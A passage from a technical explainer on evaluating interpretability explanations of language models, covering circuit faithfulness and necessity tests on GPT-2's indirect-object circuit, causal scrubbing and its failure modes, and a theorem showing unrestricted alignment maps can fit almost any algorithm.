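The team tested the heads' specific roles as well as whether the heads matter. For the name movers, they calculated what each head would write if it attended fully to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens more than 95% of the time, compared with less than 20% for an average head. They also found that the signal about the repeated name mostly encodes the name's position. When they replaced the outputs of the duplicate token and induction heads with outputs from sentences with a different position signal, the logit difference fell by at least 88% of the drop caused by patching the S-inhibition heads. Outputs from sentences with a different name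 in the same position caused less than 8% of that drop.

The team left the MLPs running throughout. GPT-2 small can't do the task at all without the MLPs after the first layer, so the circuit explains how attention heads move information about names while the MLPs work as usual.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Write F(M) for the full model's average logit difference, and F(C) for the average when every head outside the circuit C has its ablated value. Wang and colleagues proposed three criteria:

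- Faithfulness: the gap between F(M) and F(C) is small.
- Completeness: the gap stays small after removing any set K of the circuit's heads from both the circuit and the model.
- Minimality: for every head in the circuit, there is some set K such that, once K is gone, removing that head as well makes a clear difference to the circuit's performance.

The 26-head circuit had a faithfulness gap of 0.46, so it kept 87% of the logit difference. A simpler circuit that left out the backup and negative name movers, among other heads, had a gap of only 0.1, so faithfulness alone gives no reason to prefer the larger circuit.

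A completeness test checks whether the circuit and the model still behave alike when the same parts are removed from both. Suppose a model has two identical routes to an answer and needs only one. A circuit containing one route is perfectly faithful, but if a researcher removes that route from both the circuit and the model, the circuit fails while the model still reaches the answer. The simpler IOI circuit failed this kind of test when the team removed random sets of heads or whole groups. The 26-head circuit passed those tests, but a step-by-step search for the most damaging sets found some that left a gap of up to 3.09 between the circuit's logit difference and the model's, nearly as large as the model's original logit difference.

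The minimality criterion allows for backups, because a head with a backup can seem useless until the backup is also removed. When the team removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5%. Every head in the circuit passed the minimality test, although for some the effect was only about 1% of the original logit difference.

### Necessity and sufficiency

Faithfulness concerns *sufficiency*, or how much of the behaviour remains when only the circuit works normally. *Necessity* concerns how much of it disappears when only the circuit is missing. Vaidyanathan, Urbaniak and colleagues (2026), in *Slaying the Hydra*, measure both on the same scale:

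normalised faithfulness = (circuit alone − everything ablated) ÷ (full model − everything ablated)

necessity = (full model − model without the circuit) ÷ (full model − everything ablated)

As a hypothetical example, suppose the average logit difference is 3.5 for the full model, 0.5 with everything ablated, 2.9 for the circuit alone, and 2.0 for the model without the circuit. Normalised faithfulness is (2.9 − 0.5) ÷ (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.8, and necessity is (3.5 − 2.0) ÷ (3.5 − 0.5) = 0.5. The circuit alone can produce 80% of the behaviour, but the rest of the model can produce half of it without the circuit. It would therefore be misleading to say that "this circuit does the task", even though its faithfulness score is respectable.

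A necessity score can also mislead. Vaidyanathan and colleagues found that removing the backup name movers from the intact model had a larger effect than removing the main ones (0.74 against 0.14), because the backups compensate for the main ones. When the researchers stopped later heads from compensating, removing the main name movers had the larger effect. A component may also be needed for a task only because it is needed for nearly every task, as a head that handles basic grammar might be. To detect this, the researchers subtract the average damage that removing the circuit does to other tasks.

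Normalised scores become unreliable when the denominator is close to zero. *Demystifying Variance in Circuit Discovery of LLMs* (Wu, Tonin and Cevher, 2026) gives an example from subject–verb agreement, the task of choosing a singular or plural verb to match the noun. On one prompt, a circuit with 31 connections had an error of 0.27, where 0 is perfect, while some larger circuits had errors of about 80. Extreme scores mostly came from prompts on which the full model showed almost no preference, so dividing by that preference magnified small differences. Averaging over many prompts before dividing reduces this problem, but an average can hide which prompts the circuit gets wrong.

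### Circuits that leave out the model's mistakes

Suppose a model has logit differences of 5, 4, 4 and −1 on four prompts, and a circuit has a logit difference of 3 on each. Both average 3, so normalised faithfulness is a perfect 1, even though the model gets the fourth prompt wrong and the circuit gets it right.

In *Rethinking Circuit Evaluation*, Zhang, Geng and colleagues (2026) found that well-known circuits behave much like this. They split prompts by whether the model answers them correctly, then measured how often a circuit gives the same answer as the model in each group. GPT-2 small got 884 of 100,000 IOI prompts wrong. They tested the circuits on all 884 and on 10,000 of the prompts it got right.

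They tested the 26-head circuit and three circuits that automated methods had found. ACDC removes connections one at a time if the output barely changes. EAP-IG uses gradients to estimate how much each connection matters, and Edge Pruning learns which connections to keep. These are the results under mean ablation:

| Circuit | Size | Normalised faithfulness | Agreement where the model is right | Agreement where the model is wrong |
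|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | 26 heads | 0.956 | 99.5% | 15.2% |
| ACDC | 402 connections | 1.167 | 97.3% | 11.8% |
| EAP-IG | 6,498 connections | 0.987 | 99.1% | 41.7% |
| Edge Pruning | 256–268 connections | 1.486 | 98.3% | 11.4% |

Only two names are possible answers, so a circuit that doesn't reproduce one of the model's errors gives the right answer. The 26-head circuit answered correctly on about 85% of the prompts that GPT-2 small got wrong. The automated methods chose connections to match the model's whole output, including its mistakes, so they had no built-in bias toward right answers.

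The pattern was weaker and less regular on other tasks. In a small model that fills in argument names in the documentation of Python functions, a hand-built circuit matched 77.1% of the model's correct answers and 35.8% of its errors. An EAP-IG circuit for the same task matched slightly more of the errors (69.4%) than of the correct answers (65.6%). The team also tested versions of Llama, Gemma and Qwen on multiple-choice science questions and subtraction. On the harder science questions, a circuit with 1% of the connections in Gemma-2 2B matched 80.3% of correct answers and 54.4% of errors. Errors made up 38% of the examples used to find that circuit, so their rarity can't explain the gap.

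Part of the gap could arise because models tend to make mistakes when two answers have similar scores, and a small inaccuracy in the circuit can then change the choice. Zhang and colleagues checked this by comparing errors with correct answers whose scores were equally close. For one Llama circuit on the science questions, this restriction lowered agreement on correct answers from 80.0% to 46.7%, below the 54.9% agreement on errors. On IOI the gap hardly changed, with the 26-head circuit matching 94.9% of close correct answers and 14.8% of errors. The evidence that circuits miss something specific about errors is therefore much stronger for IOI than for the science questions.

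The team also searched for what the IOI circuit was missing, testing extra heads at particular positions, and settled on 63 additions to the original 26. On 26,000 new prompts, agreement on errors rose from 14.2% to 75.1%, while agreement on correct answers fell from 99.3% to 98.9%. Random additions of the same kind reached at most 41.3% on errors, and biasing the original circuit towards the subject's name reached 20.4%. Because errors are so rare, overall agreement rose only from about 98.6% to 98.7%, so a single overall score would barely show the improvement.

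Some of the new heads responded to the object in the sentence. In one prompt, Sara and Courtney go to the hospital and "Courtney gave a bone to" should lead to "Sara", but GPT-2 small gives "Courtney" a higher probability. The team replaced the information that the added heads read from the object's position with information from a version of the sentence where the object was a snack. The enlarged circuit then gave the right name on 107 of the 137 errors that it had newly reproduced. Much of the effect passed through the S-inhibition heads, which did less to keep the name movers from attending to the subject.

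The original explanation involves only the names and gives the object no role. It still describes how GPT-2 small usually finds the right name, since the model errs on fewer than 1% of the prompts. But it omits a cause of the model's behavior on these prompts, because the object sometimes determines the answer. It would also do little to help someone find out why the model made a particular mistake.

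### When faithfulness prefers the worse circuit

Replacing everything outside a circuit also changes the inputs to the circuit's own components. A circuit might score well because it handles these unusual inputs, not because it captures what the model normally does. In *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026) call this *context distortion* and test whether it leads researchers to choose the wrong circuit.

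They compared pairs of circuits of equal size. They gave each circuit a faithfulness score based on how closely its output probabilities matched the full model's on one set of prompts. On separate prompts, they measured how often the circuit gave the same answer as the model, using resampling ablation for everything outside the circuit. They call a pair *misranked* if the circuit with the better faithfulness score reproduces the model's answers less often. In the Greater-Than task, the model completes a range of years and the second year must be later, so they counted valid answers instead of matching ones.

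Misranking occurred even without a discovery method. The team took published circuits for IOI, Greater-Than and two other tasks, and replaced some of each circuit's parts with parts from outside it. Depending on the task, the faithfulness score misranked 4.4% to 7.8% of pairs of edited circuits when it also used resampling ablation, and 19% to 53% when it used zero ablation.

Among circuits that four automated methods had found for the same tasks, ranking by faithfulness under resampling got 13.2% to 24.4% of pairs wrong, depending on the method. Choosing at random would get about half wrong, so faithfulness is still a useful guide. In misranked pairs, the preferred circuit reproduced on average only 0.9 to 2.0 percentage points fewer of the model's answers. With only 100 test prompts per task, some of these reversals could be due to chance. Rankings were worse under zero ablation, which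 misranked 43% of pairs for one method, with an average loss of nearly 12 points.

To test whether context distortion was responsible, the team selected 100 misranked pairs in which the reversal appeared on both sets of prompts and caused a loss of at least half a point. They left the circuits unchanged but restored some of the signals from outside them to the values they had in the intact model on the same prompt. In 96 of the 100 pairs, restoring some set of these signals made the better circuit rank higher by faithfulness score on both sets of prompts. For 60 pairs, restoring signals going into about 5% of the eligible components was enough.

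This is good evidence that the altered inputs contribute to misranking, but it doesn't provide a better score. The search tried up to 50 restorations per pair, so the 96% is the share of pairs that at least one restoration fixed. All of these pairs were misranked, and the same treatment might spoil correct rankings. Geng and colleagues also acknowledge that a restored signal may supply information that the circuit couldn't have computed on its own. Their measure of which circuit is better is also limited, because a circuit can give the same answers as the model for different reasons.

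### Different wordings, different circuits

The circuit researchers find for a task can depend on how they word the prompts, although they usually call it *the* circuit for that task. Studies of this compare two circuits by their overlap, which is the number of connections they share divided by the number that appear in at least one of them. Overlap ranges from 0 for circuits with no shared connections to 1 for identical circuits.

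Wu and colleagues found a separate circuit for each of 1,000 subject–verb agreement prompts in GPT-2 small. The sentence templates fell into two groups, and circuits overlapped substantially within a group but hardly at all between groups. In one case, they patched a circuit found on one prompt to encourage plural verbs on another, and the model moved towards singular verbs instead. Models trained to have very few non-zero weights tend to have smaller circuits, but the ones they tested still used different circuits for different templates.

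Wu and colleagues' results show that a circuit found on one set of templates needs testing on others before anyone calls it the circuit for the task. They also conclude that a comprehensive circuit for a task may be out of reach, because the number of possible templates is unlimited. Their result doesn't require this conclusion, since many templates shared a circuit and there could be far fewer distinct circuits than wordings.

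The same attention heads can perform a task in different ways, so a list of heads could stay the same while the explanation changes. In *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models*, Franco, Rohr and colleagues (2026) traced which signals cause each attention head to attend where it does on individual IOI prompts. The resulting circuits clustered by the order of the names in GPT-2 small and by wording in Pythia-160M, another small model. Heads received different signals in different clusters, and the model identified the right name in different ways. When the team posed the task in several languages, the model reused components but often sent language-specific signals between them.

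*Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (Méloux, Portet and Peyrard, 2025) found much less sensitivity to wording. Circuits from paraphrased sets of prompts had an overlap of 0.80, averaged over the models and tasks tested. Randomly resampling the *same* prompts, with some repeated and others left out, changed the circuits more, giving an overlap of 0.56. These results probably differ from Wu and colleagues' near-zero overlap because Wu and colleagues compared circuits for single prompts, while Méloux and colleagues averaged over a whole set of prompts before choosing a circuit, which can blend several circuits into one.

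Some of the instability comes from the discovery methods. On the Greater-Than task in a one-billion-parameter Llama model, one choice of settings produced a circuit with an overlap of only 0.09 with the most typical circuit, though the two made about the same number of errors. But when the team measured effects exactly in GPT-2 small, a connection's effect still typically differed between prompts by about half its average size. The team recommends repeating the search on at least 100 resampled datasets and tentatively suggests calling a circuit stable if the average overlap is above 0.8.

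A search can fail even when the model has a small circuit for the prompt. In *Query Circuits* (2025), EAP-IG didn't find a faithful circuit from one IOI prompt, but found small, faithful ones from paraphrases of it.

### A guarantee of stability

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Circuits*, use voting to make circuit discovery more stable. They run an existing discovery method 1,000 times, and in each run they delete every example prompt with probability p. If the method selects a connection in a large enough share of runs, above a threshold τ, they certify the connection as part of the circuit. If the method leaves it out in more than that share, they certify it as outside. Otherwise they abstain, and the certified circuit doesn't include it. (They also allow a margin for the fact that 1,000 runs give only an estimate.)

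The guarantee covers any change to the dataset that adds, removes or replaces up to r examples, where

r = log(1.5 − τ) ÷ log p, rounded down

The formula follows from the probability, pʳ, that a run deletes all r changed examples. The changes make no difference to such a run, so they can lower a connection's share of the votes by at most 1 − pʳ. A share that starts above τ therefore stays above one half as long as pʳ is at least 1.5 − τ.

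With p = 0.6 and τ = 0.95, r is 1, so the guarantee covers a change to a single example. Raising r to 59 at the same threshold requires p = 0.99. Each run then uses only about one example in a hundred, so the method needs a large dataset. Anani and colleagues slightly overstate the guarantee when they say that the certified decisions don't change within this radius. With p = 0.6, changing one example could lower a connection's share from 96% to 56%, so the connection would lose its certificate even though it kept its majority.

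The certified circuits were also smaller. On IOI in GPT-2 small, a certified circuit with 12.9% of the connections answered every prompt correctly, while EAP-IG alone needed 30%. On Greater-Than the figures were 1% and 4%. On altered prompts from a harder version of IOI, the certified circuit reached 91% accuracy, compared with 85% for EAP-IG and 79% for the full model.

Zhang and colleagues found a circuit that beats the model by 12 points. The circuit doesn't reproduce the model's behaviour, because on at least 12% of the prompts it gives the right answer and the model gives a wrong one. The guarantee protects against a circuit that depends on a few particular prompts. It offers little protection against rewording, because paraphrasing a dataset changes every example, and it doesn't show that the circuit is faithful or that its parts do what researchers think they do.

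### From a list of parts to an explanation

A circuit that passes a faithfulness test can produce most of the measured behaviour, on average, for the tested prompts and under the chosen ablation. If it also passes a necessity test, the intact model depends on it. These are causal findings about where the behaviour comes from. They don't establish that the model detects the repeated name, suppresses it and copies the other one, because the same 26 heads would pass both tests even if nobody had worked out their roles.

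Wang and colleagues also tested the explanation by using it to predict a failure. If the model finds the right name by ruling out the repeated one, repeating both names should cause errors. They added a sentence about Mary, such as "Mary had a good day", just before the part in which John gives something away. The model then gave the wrong name the higher probability on 23.4% of such prompts, up from 0.7% without the extra sentence. When the extra sentence was about John instead, the figure was 0.4%.

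The prediction required an account of what the heads do, beyond a list of them. It is still modest evidence. Wang and colleagues admit that someone could have found these examples without the circuit, and they don't fully understand how the model processes them. The S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which their analysis doesn't cover. A more systematic test would use interventions to check every step of the proposed explanation, as a method called causal scrubbing tries to do.

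## Causal scrubbing as a test of a whole hypothesis

Redwood Research's *Causal Scrubbing* (2022) introduced a method that tests an explanation of which parts of a network matter and what each one does, and scores it as a whole with a single number.

A hypothesis in causal scrubbing consists of a graph of the network's computation, a smaller graph of the computation that researchers think it performs, and a mapping from the nodes of the smaller graph to parts of the network. The mapping implies which activations are interchangeable, though it doesn't specify which activation stands for which value. If an attention head records only whether a sentence is a question, its output on one question should work as well as its output on any other. If a part of the network has no counterpart in the smaller graph, its output on any input should work equally well.

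Causal scrubbing makes all of these replacements at once, each chosen at random from the permitted ones. It then compares the network's average loss, which measures how wrong its outputs are, before and after the replacements.

### The recursion on a small function

In a simplified version of Redwood's causal scrubbing example, a network reads three numbers, each from 1 to 6, and outputs "true" if either of the first two is greater than 3. Part A checks whether the first number is greater than 3, part B does the same for the second, and part C processes the third. Part D outputs "true" if A or B is true, and ignores C. The correct hypothesis is that A, B and D have these roles and C is irrelevant to the output.

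The algorithm starts at the output and works backwards:

1. Draw a reference input, such as (5, 2, 1). The right answer is "true".
2. According to the hypothesis, D has the same value on every input whose answer is "true". Pick one of these at random, such as (2, 6, 4).
3. On (2, 6, 4), A is false and B is true. Pick a random input on which A is false, such as (1, 5, 3), and another on which B is true, such as (6, 4, 2). Take C from any input.
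4. Do the same for whatever feeds into A and B. Only the first number matters to A, for example, so the other two can come from anywhere.
5. Run D on the results. False or true gives "true", which is the right answer for (5, 2, 1).

None of the values came from the reference input, yet the answer is right. It is also right for every other permitted set of swaps, so the error rate stays at zero.

Suppose a researcher thinks that B checks whether the second number is *even*. This hypothesis names the right parts, so a circuit test would not count against it. But take the reference input (2, 1, 4), for which the right answer is "false". The hypothesis permits replacing B with its value on (6, 5, 2), because the second number is odd in both inputs. B is true on (6, 5, 2) because 5 is greater than 3, so the network wrongly answers "true". Over all the permitted swaps, the error rate rises from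 0 to 7/27, or about 26%.

Redwood reports such results as

loss recovered = (shuffled loss − scrubbed loss) ÷ (shuffled loss − original loss)

The shuffled loss is the network's loss when the right answers are randomly reassigned among the inputs. In this example it is 37.5%, so the false hypothesis recovers 31% of the loss. A hypothesis that gave B no role would recover 33%, slightly more than one that gives it the wrong role.

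In a real network, several later parts often use the output of the same earlier part. Causal scrubbing gives each later part a separate copy of the earlier one, run on its own inputs, so a single run can combine many more inputs than ordinary activation patching does. The computation required can grow exponentially with the size of the hypothesis.

### Results on parentheses and induction

In *Rigorously Testing Interpretability Hypotheses Using Causal Scrubbing*, a longer account of the same work, Chan, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues first tried the method on a three-layer transformer that classifies strings of up to 40 parentheses as balanced or unbalanced. A string is balanced if it has equal numbers of opening and closing parentheses and each closing parenthesis comes after the opening one it matches. Earlier work had led the team to think that two attention heads compared the counts and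 a third checked the order.

| Hypothesis | Loss | Accuracy | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (the intact model) | 0.0003 | 100% | 100% |
| Two heads compare the counts and one checks the order | 0.52 | 88% | 88% |
| The two heads also check that the string starts with "(" | 0.30 | 91% | 93% |
| The same, plus how the two heads get their information | 0.53 | 87% | 88% |
| The same, plus how the third head gets its information | 0.68 | 88% | 84% |
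| The same, plus how all three heads get their information | 1.22 | 82% | 72% |
| None (shuffled answers) | 4.30 | 61% | 0% |

The score falls as the hypothesis becomes more detailed, because each added claim permits more swaps that could go wrong. Testing the most detailed hypothesis combines up to 51 inputs in one run, and one misleading signal at any position can make the third head treat a balanced string as unbalanced.

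The first hypothesis was wrong about what two of its three heads do, yet it recovered 88% of the loss. The feature in that hypothesis usually agrees with the right one in this dataset, and Chan and colleagues point out that the score alone did not clearly indicate a problem.

Making a hypothesis more detailed can also raise its score for a bad reason. An early hypothesis about the third head recovered 77%. The team then made it more specific by splitting the signal at each position into several terms, which scrubbing could draw from different inputs, and the score rose to 84%. They concluded that mixing the terms had diluted a misleading signal, so they didn't accept the increase as evidence for the more specific claim.

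Their second subject was induction in a language model with two layers of attention heads and no MLPs. When a text contains "Mr. Dursley" and later "Mrs. Durs", an induction head predicts "ley". In the standard account, a head in the first layer records at "ley" that the previous token was "urs". At the second "urs", the induction head attends to the position with that record and copies its token, "ley".

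An attention head compares a *query* from the current position with a *key* from each position it can attend to, and copies *values* from the positions that match best. The team tested the standard account of each separately. Limiting the values to their supposed source recovered 90% of the loss. The figure was 79% for the keys and 51% for the queries, and only 35% for all three together. (Zero here means the loss when the induction heads run on unrelated text, so these percentages aren't comparable with those for parentheses.)

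The team then improved the hypothesis step by step. Including the average effect of the other first-layer heads raised the score to 62%, and letting the queries and keys depend on the last three tokens raised it to 76%. Three first-layer heads attend to earlier copies of the current token. Treating them as if they attended only to the current token raised the score to 86%. Adding a rough rule for when the previous-token head behaves unusually, such as around quotation marks, raised it to 89%. So the induction heads in this model use more information than the standard account includes, though the final hypothesis is much harder to state.

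It isn't clear how good a score of 89% or 72% is. Buck Shlegeris, one of the method's authors, wrote a few months later in the comments on Redwood Research's post that he had been wrong to think he knew how to interpret these numbers. He would have been inclined to call an explanation basically correct if it scored 95%. With lower scores, he couldn't tell whether the explanation was missing minor factors or was too incomplete to be useful.

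### How false hypotheses pass

Scheurer, Phil3 and colleagues (2023), in *Practical Pitfalls of Causal Scrubbing*, applied the method to small hand-made computations whose workings they already knew, to find out when it goes wrong. One computation added four digits in a fixed order. Of the 24 possible hypotheses about that order, the correct one had a scrubbed loss of 0, and so did the one that only swapped the first two digits. Hypotheses that got more of the steps wrong had higher losses.

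The method failed when errors cancelled. In one example, a network adds several digits and a last number that is always +1 or −1, but mistakenly adds 2 to the total. A false hypothesis treats the last number as irrelevant, which allows scrubbing to replace it with the last number from any other input. If the other digits are 4, 9 and 6, there are four equally likely cases:

| Actual last number | Number swapped in | Right total | Network's output | Error |
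|---|---|---|---|---|
| +1 | +1 | 20 | 22 | 2 |
| +1 | −1 | 20 | 20 | 0 |
| −1 | −1 | 18 | 20 | 2 |
| −1 | +1 | 18 | 22 | 4 |

The average error is 2, the same as before scrubbing, so the false hypothesis recovers 100% of the loss. The network isn't guessing, because shuffled answers would give an average error of 6.

This kind of cancellation requires a model that makes errors. If a model already has the lowest possible loss on every input, no swap can lower the loss on one input to offset an increase on another. The parentheses model came close to that minimum, but a language model never does on ordinary text. Scheurer and colleagues recommend looking at the loss on individual inputs, which would reveal the cancellation here because the error changes in half of the cases.

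That check would miss effects that cancel within a single output. In an example from Chan and colleagues, an induction head adds 10 to the score of the right token, an inhibitory head subtracts 3, and other parts add 3. The total is still 10, so a hypothesis that includes only the induction head accounts for all of it while omitting the other two influences.

A true but incomplete hypothesis can also pass. Scheurer and colleagues built a computation that checks whether 1/x is less than 1/y for positive x and y, and tested the hypothesis that it checks whether x is greater than y. The two checks always agree, so the scrubbed loss was 0, even though the hypothesis leaves out the division. Similarly, "this part sorts a list" is compatible with any sorting algorithm, and scrubbing can distinguish the algorithms only if the hypothesis specifies their intermediate steps. Because scrubbing checks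 agreement only on the test data, two procedures that both pass could also behave very differently on other inputs.

Some hypotheses pass because the dataset lacks suitable inputs to test them. Redwood imagines a hypothesis about texts with a particular first name at positions 12, 45 and 317 and a particular surname at three other positions. Probably only one text in the dataset fits. Its only permitted replacement is then itself, so the loss can't change. Continuous quantities cause a similar problem, because scrubbing requires exact agreement and two inputs may never have exactly the same value. Researchers could make up for the missing inputs by writing new ones with the required property.

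### Predictions and adversaries

Shlegeris replied to Scheurer and colleagues that the scrubbed loss is best understood as a prediction. If the hypothesis is true, making every swap it permits shouldn't change the average loss. A change is evidence against the hypothesis, but the absence of one doesn't prove it, since a false hypothesis can also lead to a correct prediction.

An early commenter worried that the method is too strict. Shlegeris replied that he didn't see how a network could have the proposed structure and still fail the test. That is a good answer for a hypothesis meant to be exact, but most hypotheses are approximations. Redwood Research acknowledges that it is inconsistent to permit only perfectly matched swaps while being willing to accept hypotheses that don't fully preserve performance.

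Chan and colleagues also propose letting an adversary add claims to a hypothesis. The combined hypothesis permits a swap only if both the original and the addition permit it. If the addition changes the score a lot, the original left out something that matters.

They illustrate the need for this with a game in which a model has to guess one bit of a scrambled number. In easy rounds, a right answer earns 2 points and a wrong one loses 1. In hard rounds, a right answer earns 10 points and a wrong one loses 20. The model can't unscramble numbers, so it guesses in easy rounds and answers "I don't know" in hard ones, which scores 0. On average it earns 0.25 points a round.

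Under the false hypothesis that the model knows the answer in hard rounds, scrubbing can replace a hard round with an easy one in which the model happened to guess the bit that the hard round needed. This occurs half the time, and the average rises to about 2.6 points. The scrubbed model does better than the real one because the swaps allowed by the hypothesis give it right answers. If an adversary adds the claim that the model treats easy and hard rounds differently, scrubbing can no longer swap them, and the average drops back to 0.25.

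Adding claims doesn't expose every false hypothesis. In the example with the extra 2, the average error stays at 2 however the adversary divides up the inputs, because swaps from +1 to −1 are as common as the reverse within each group. A stronger adversary, who could choose the worst permitted swap for each input, would always insert +1 and raise the average error to 3. Chan and colleagues also had no general solution for an adversary who wants to divide the network's computation into parts that don't fit the original graph.

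### Two different demands on a swap

Causal scrubbing and causal abstraction both replace some of a network's activations with activations from other inputs. In causal abstraction, many of these swaps should change the answer, and the researcher checks that it changes as the algorithm predicts. In causal scrubbing, the researcher intervenes only on the network, using swaps that should leave its behaviour unchanged.

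The network that compares two pairs of objects answers no on an input where only the second pair differs. In causal abstraction, swapping in the values from an input whose second pair matches should change the answer to yes. Causal scrubbing would draw replacement values only from inputs where the second pair also differs, so the answer should remain no.

*A comparison of causal scrubbing, causal abstractions, and related methods* (Jenner, Garriga-Alonso and Zverev, 2023) shows that each method accepts some hypotheses that another rejects. A hypothesis that every detail of the input matters at every step permits no real swaps, so it always passes scrubbing. It can fail a test of causal abstraction, because replacing one of its parts may not change the output as the hypothesis predicts. Interchange intervention accuracy also scores each swap separately, so an improvement on one input can't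 make up for damage on another. But scrubbing uses separate copies, so it can try combinations of inputs that ordinary interchange interventions can't produce, and some false hypotheses fail only on those combinations.

A commenter on the Redwood post asked whether researchers could also make swaps that should change the behaviour, and check that they do. A member of the team thought this might be a good idea, but warned that such swaps could put the network in states it never normally reaches, where even a correct hypothesis might fail the test.

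## Why too many explanations can pass the causal test

Passing a causal test is strong evidence for an explanation only if rival explanations would fail it, and often some of them would pass too. One reason is that the alignment map, which translates activations into an algorithm's variables, can be flexible enough to fit almost any algorithm. But even under strict rules about maps, a very small network can have thousands of explanations that pass perfectly.

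### A theorem about unrestricted maps

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved the theorem mentioned earlier: with any invertible map allowed, a network that solves a task matches every algorithm for that task. The match is exact. It holds for every interchange intervention, including swaps whose replacement values come from runs that already contain a swap. The theorem makes five assumptions:

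1. Someone could list the possible inputs one after another, as is true of all finite texts.
2. Two different inputs never produce identical activations at any layer.
3. At every layer, and for every possible answer, some setting of the activations makes the later layers give that answer without a tie.
4. The network is deep and wide enough to give each of the algorithm's variables its own neuron, in the right order, with at least one neuron left over in every layer.
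5. The network solves the task.

None of these assumptions restricts the steps by which the network reaches its answers.

A layer with only two numbers is enough to show why the theorem holds. In the two-names task, an algorithm can use one internal variable to record the order of the names. In "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a drink to", the order is ABBA and the right answer is the first name, Mary. If Mary gives the drink, the order is ABAB and the right answer is the second name, John.

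We number all the texts, and the map gives the activations for text 17 the new coordinates (17, 17), those for text 42 (42, 42), and so on. This is possible because no two texts share the same activations. The first coordinate stands for the order of the names, which we can look up from the text's number, and the second is the spare coordinate.

Suppose text 17 is the ABBA sentence above and text 42 has the order ABAB. Swapping the first coordinate of text 42 into text 17 gives (42, 17). No text produces this state, so the map's designer can choose which activations it stands for. According to the algorithm, the answer should now be "John", so the designer picks activations that make the later layers output "John". The third assumption guarantees that such activations exist, and the proof shows that there are enough to give every mismatched pair its own, which keeps the map invertible. In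 a deeper network, the spare coordinate carries the information forward so that the designer can do the same at the next layer.

The network in this example may never have compared the order of the names. The map holds the right response to every possible swap, so the network only has to be able to produce each answer somehow. Runs without a swap require the fifth assumption. In those runs, the state (17, 17) has to translate back into text 17's own activations, so the map can't correct a wrong answer.

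The assumptions are fairly realistic for language models. Sutter and colleagues prove that a transformer with random weights almost certainly satisfies the second, if its numbers have unlimited precision. The third can fail when a model's design prevents some tokens from ever being the top choice, though they cite evidence that this is rare. The theorem's bigger limitation is that it only shows that a suitable map exists. Sutter and colleagues call it a form of extreme overfitting, and the proof gives no reason to think that anyone could learn the map from a limited number of examples or that it would work on new ones.

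### Aligning networks that can't do the task

To test whether such maps can be learned in practice, Sutter and colleagues compared three kinds. The simplest matched variables to individual neurons. The second was linear, as in distributed alignment search. The third was a reversible neural network, which can represent more complicated functions as it gets wider or deeper. They measured interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) on examples they had not used to train the maps.

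The first experiment used a trained network with three layers of 16 units. Its task was hierarchical equality, which means judging whether two pairs of inputs have the same relation, equal or unequal. With linear maps, the IIA of the pair-by-pair algorithm dropped in the third layer, much as Geiger, Wu and colleagues had found. With non-linear maps, it was close to perfect in every layer. The earlier evidence about where the network holds the results of the two comparisons therefore depends on the restriction to linear maps.

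In a related task, the network receives three pairs of objects and should answer yes if the middle pair matches and at least one of the others does too. One algorithm computes "first and middle" and "middle and last", then returns yes if either is true. Another checks the middle pair once and returns yes if it matches and "first or last" is also true. With linear maps, the second algorithm scored higher in the later layers, where the first fell towards 50%. Both were almost perfect with non-linear maps, so the scores no longer distinguished them.

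Non-linear maps also scored well on networks with random weights. On the hierarchical equality task, the most complex map reached an IIA of over 80% in the best of five runs, compared with the roughly 50% that an ineffective swap would score. As the network trained, simpler maps began to score well too.

For one algorithm, which stores the identity of the first object, interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) stayed near 50% with every map. A non-linear map could score over 99% on its training set when that set had 1,000 examples, but no more than 55% when it had 1.28 million. The reversible network used as the map was probably too small to memorise the lookup table that the proof describes.

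For the two-names task, the team tested whether four Pythia models, with 31 million to 410 million parameters, could be aligned with the algorithm that records the order of the names. Only the two larger models learn the task. Yet models of all four sizes reached a perfect IIA with random weights, and the 31M and 70M models could still be aligned after training, though less accurately.

The 410M model started to get the task right after about 3,000 training steps. An eight-layer non-linear map had nearly perfect IIA even before training began, and kept it throughout training. Maps with one or two layers reached perfect IIA only later in training. Linear maps came close to perfect IIA only in the fully trained model, and their scores rose roughly as the model's accuracy on the task did.

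A model that fails a task can have a perfect IIA for an algorithm that solves it. This can happen because every test on this task involved a swap, usually between two different sentences, and the map can introduce the answer during a swap. Without a swap, the model still gets the sentence wrong, so the algorithm can't be an exact abstraction of the model. Reporting the model's ordinary accuracy next to its IIA would expose these cases. It wouldn't help with a model that does solve the task, since several algorithms might fit that model equally well.

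### An older argument about rocks and walls

Philosophers met a similar problem when they asked what it takes for a physical object to carry out a computation. An early answer was that an object does so if we can label its physical states so that they follow one another as the computation's states do. Hilary Putnam (1988) and John Searle (1992) argued that this condition is far too easy to meet. Searle's example was a wall, which would count as running a word processor under some labelling.

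We can also match a rock to a simple machine by labelling the rock's states. Suppose the machine alternates between two states, A and B, and the rock, warming in the sun, passes through four slightly different physical states. If we label the first and third "A" and the second and fourth "B", the rock goes through A, B, A, B, just as the machine does. The match comes entirely from the labelling, which we could only write down after seeing what the rock did.

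As Geiger, Harding and Icard describe it, David Chalmers replied with stricter conditions. The physical system must divide into parts that correspond to the several components of the computation's state, and those parts must affect one another as the computation requires. The rock fails this test because nothing ensures that it would have moved to the right state if it had started in a different one.

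Geiger, Harding and Icard regard the theorem as an even stronger triviality argument than Putnam's or Searle's, because the matches it guarantees do survive interventions. They think it plausibly applies to the earlier causal accounts as well. Whether it applies to Chalmers's account depends on what counts as a part. In the proof, every new coordinate depends on the whole layer, so the construction doesn't qualify if a part has to be a separate group of neurons. But this rule would also exclude the network described earlier that stores its two inputs as a rotated mixture of two units, which the algorithm seems to describe well. A causal account therefore has to allow some changes of coordinates, and it is hard to say which ones.

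### Which maps to allow

The usual restriction to linear maps is more than a convenience, because a network's components read their inputs through weighted sums, so later layers can easily use anything stored along a direction in activation space. Consistent with this, linear maps became accurate in the 410M model only as it learned the task. Sutter and colleagues say this result inclines them to think the model stores the information linearly, but that they can't justify the inference formally.

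Not every network stores information linearly. Geiger, Harding and Icard mention small networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks encode each symbol in a vector's direction and the symbol's position in the vector's size. Geiger, Harding and Icard know of no case in which a pretrained large language model stores a causal variable non-linearly. This somewhat supports the restriction, but most of the searches they cite assumed linearity and would have missed such a variable.

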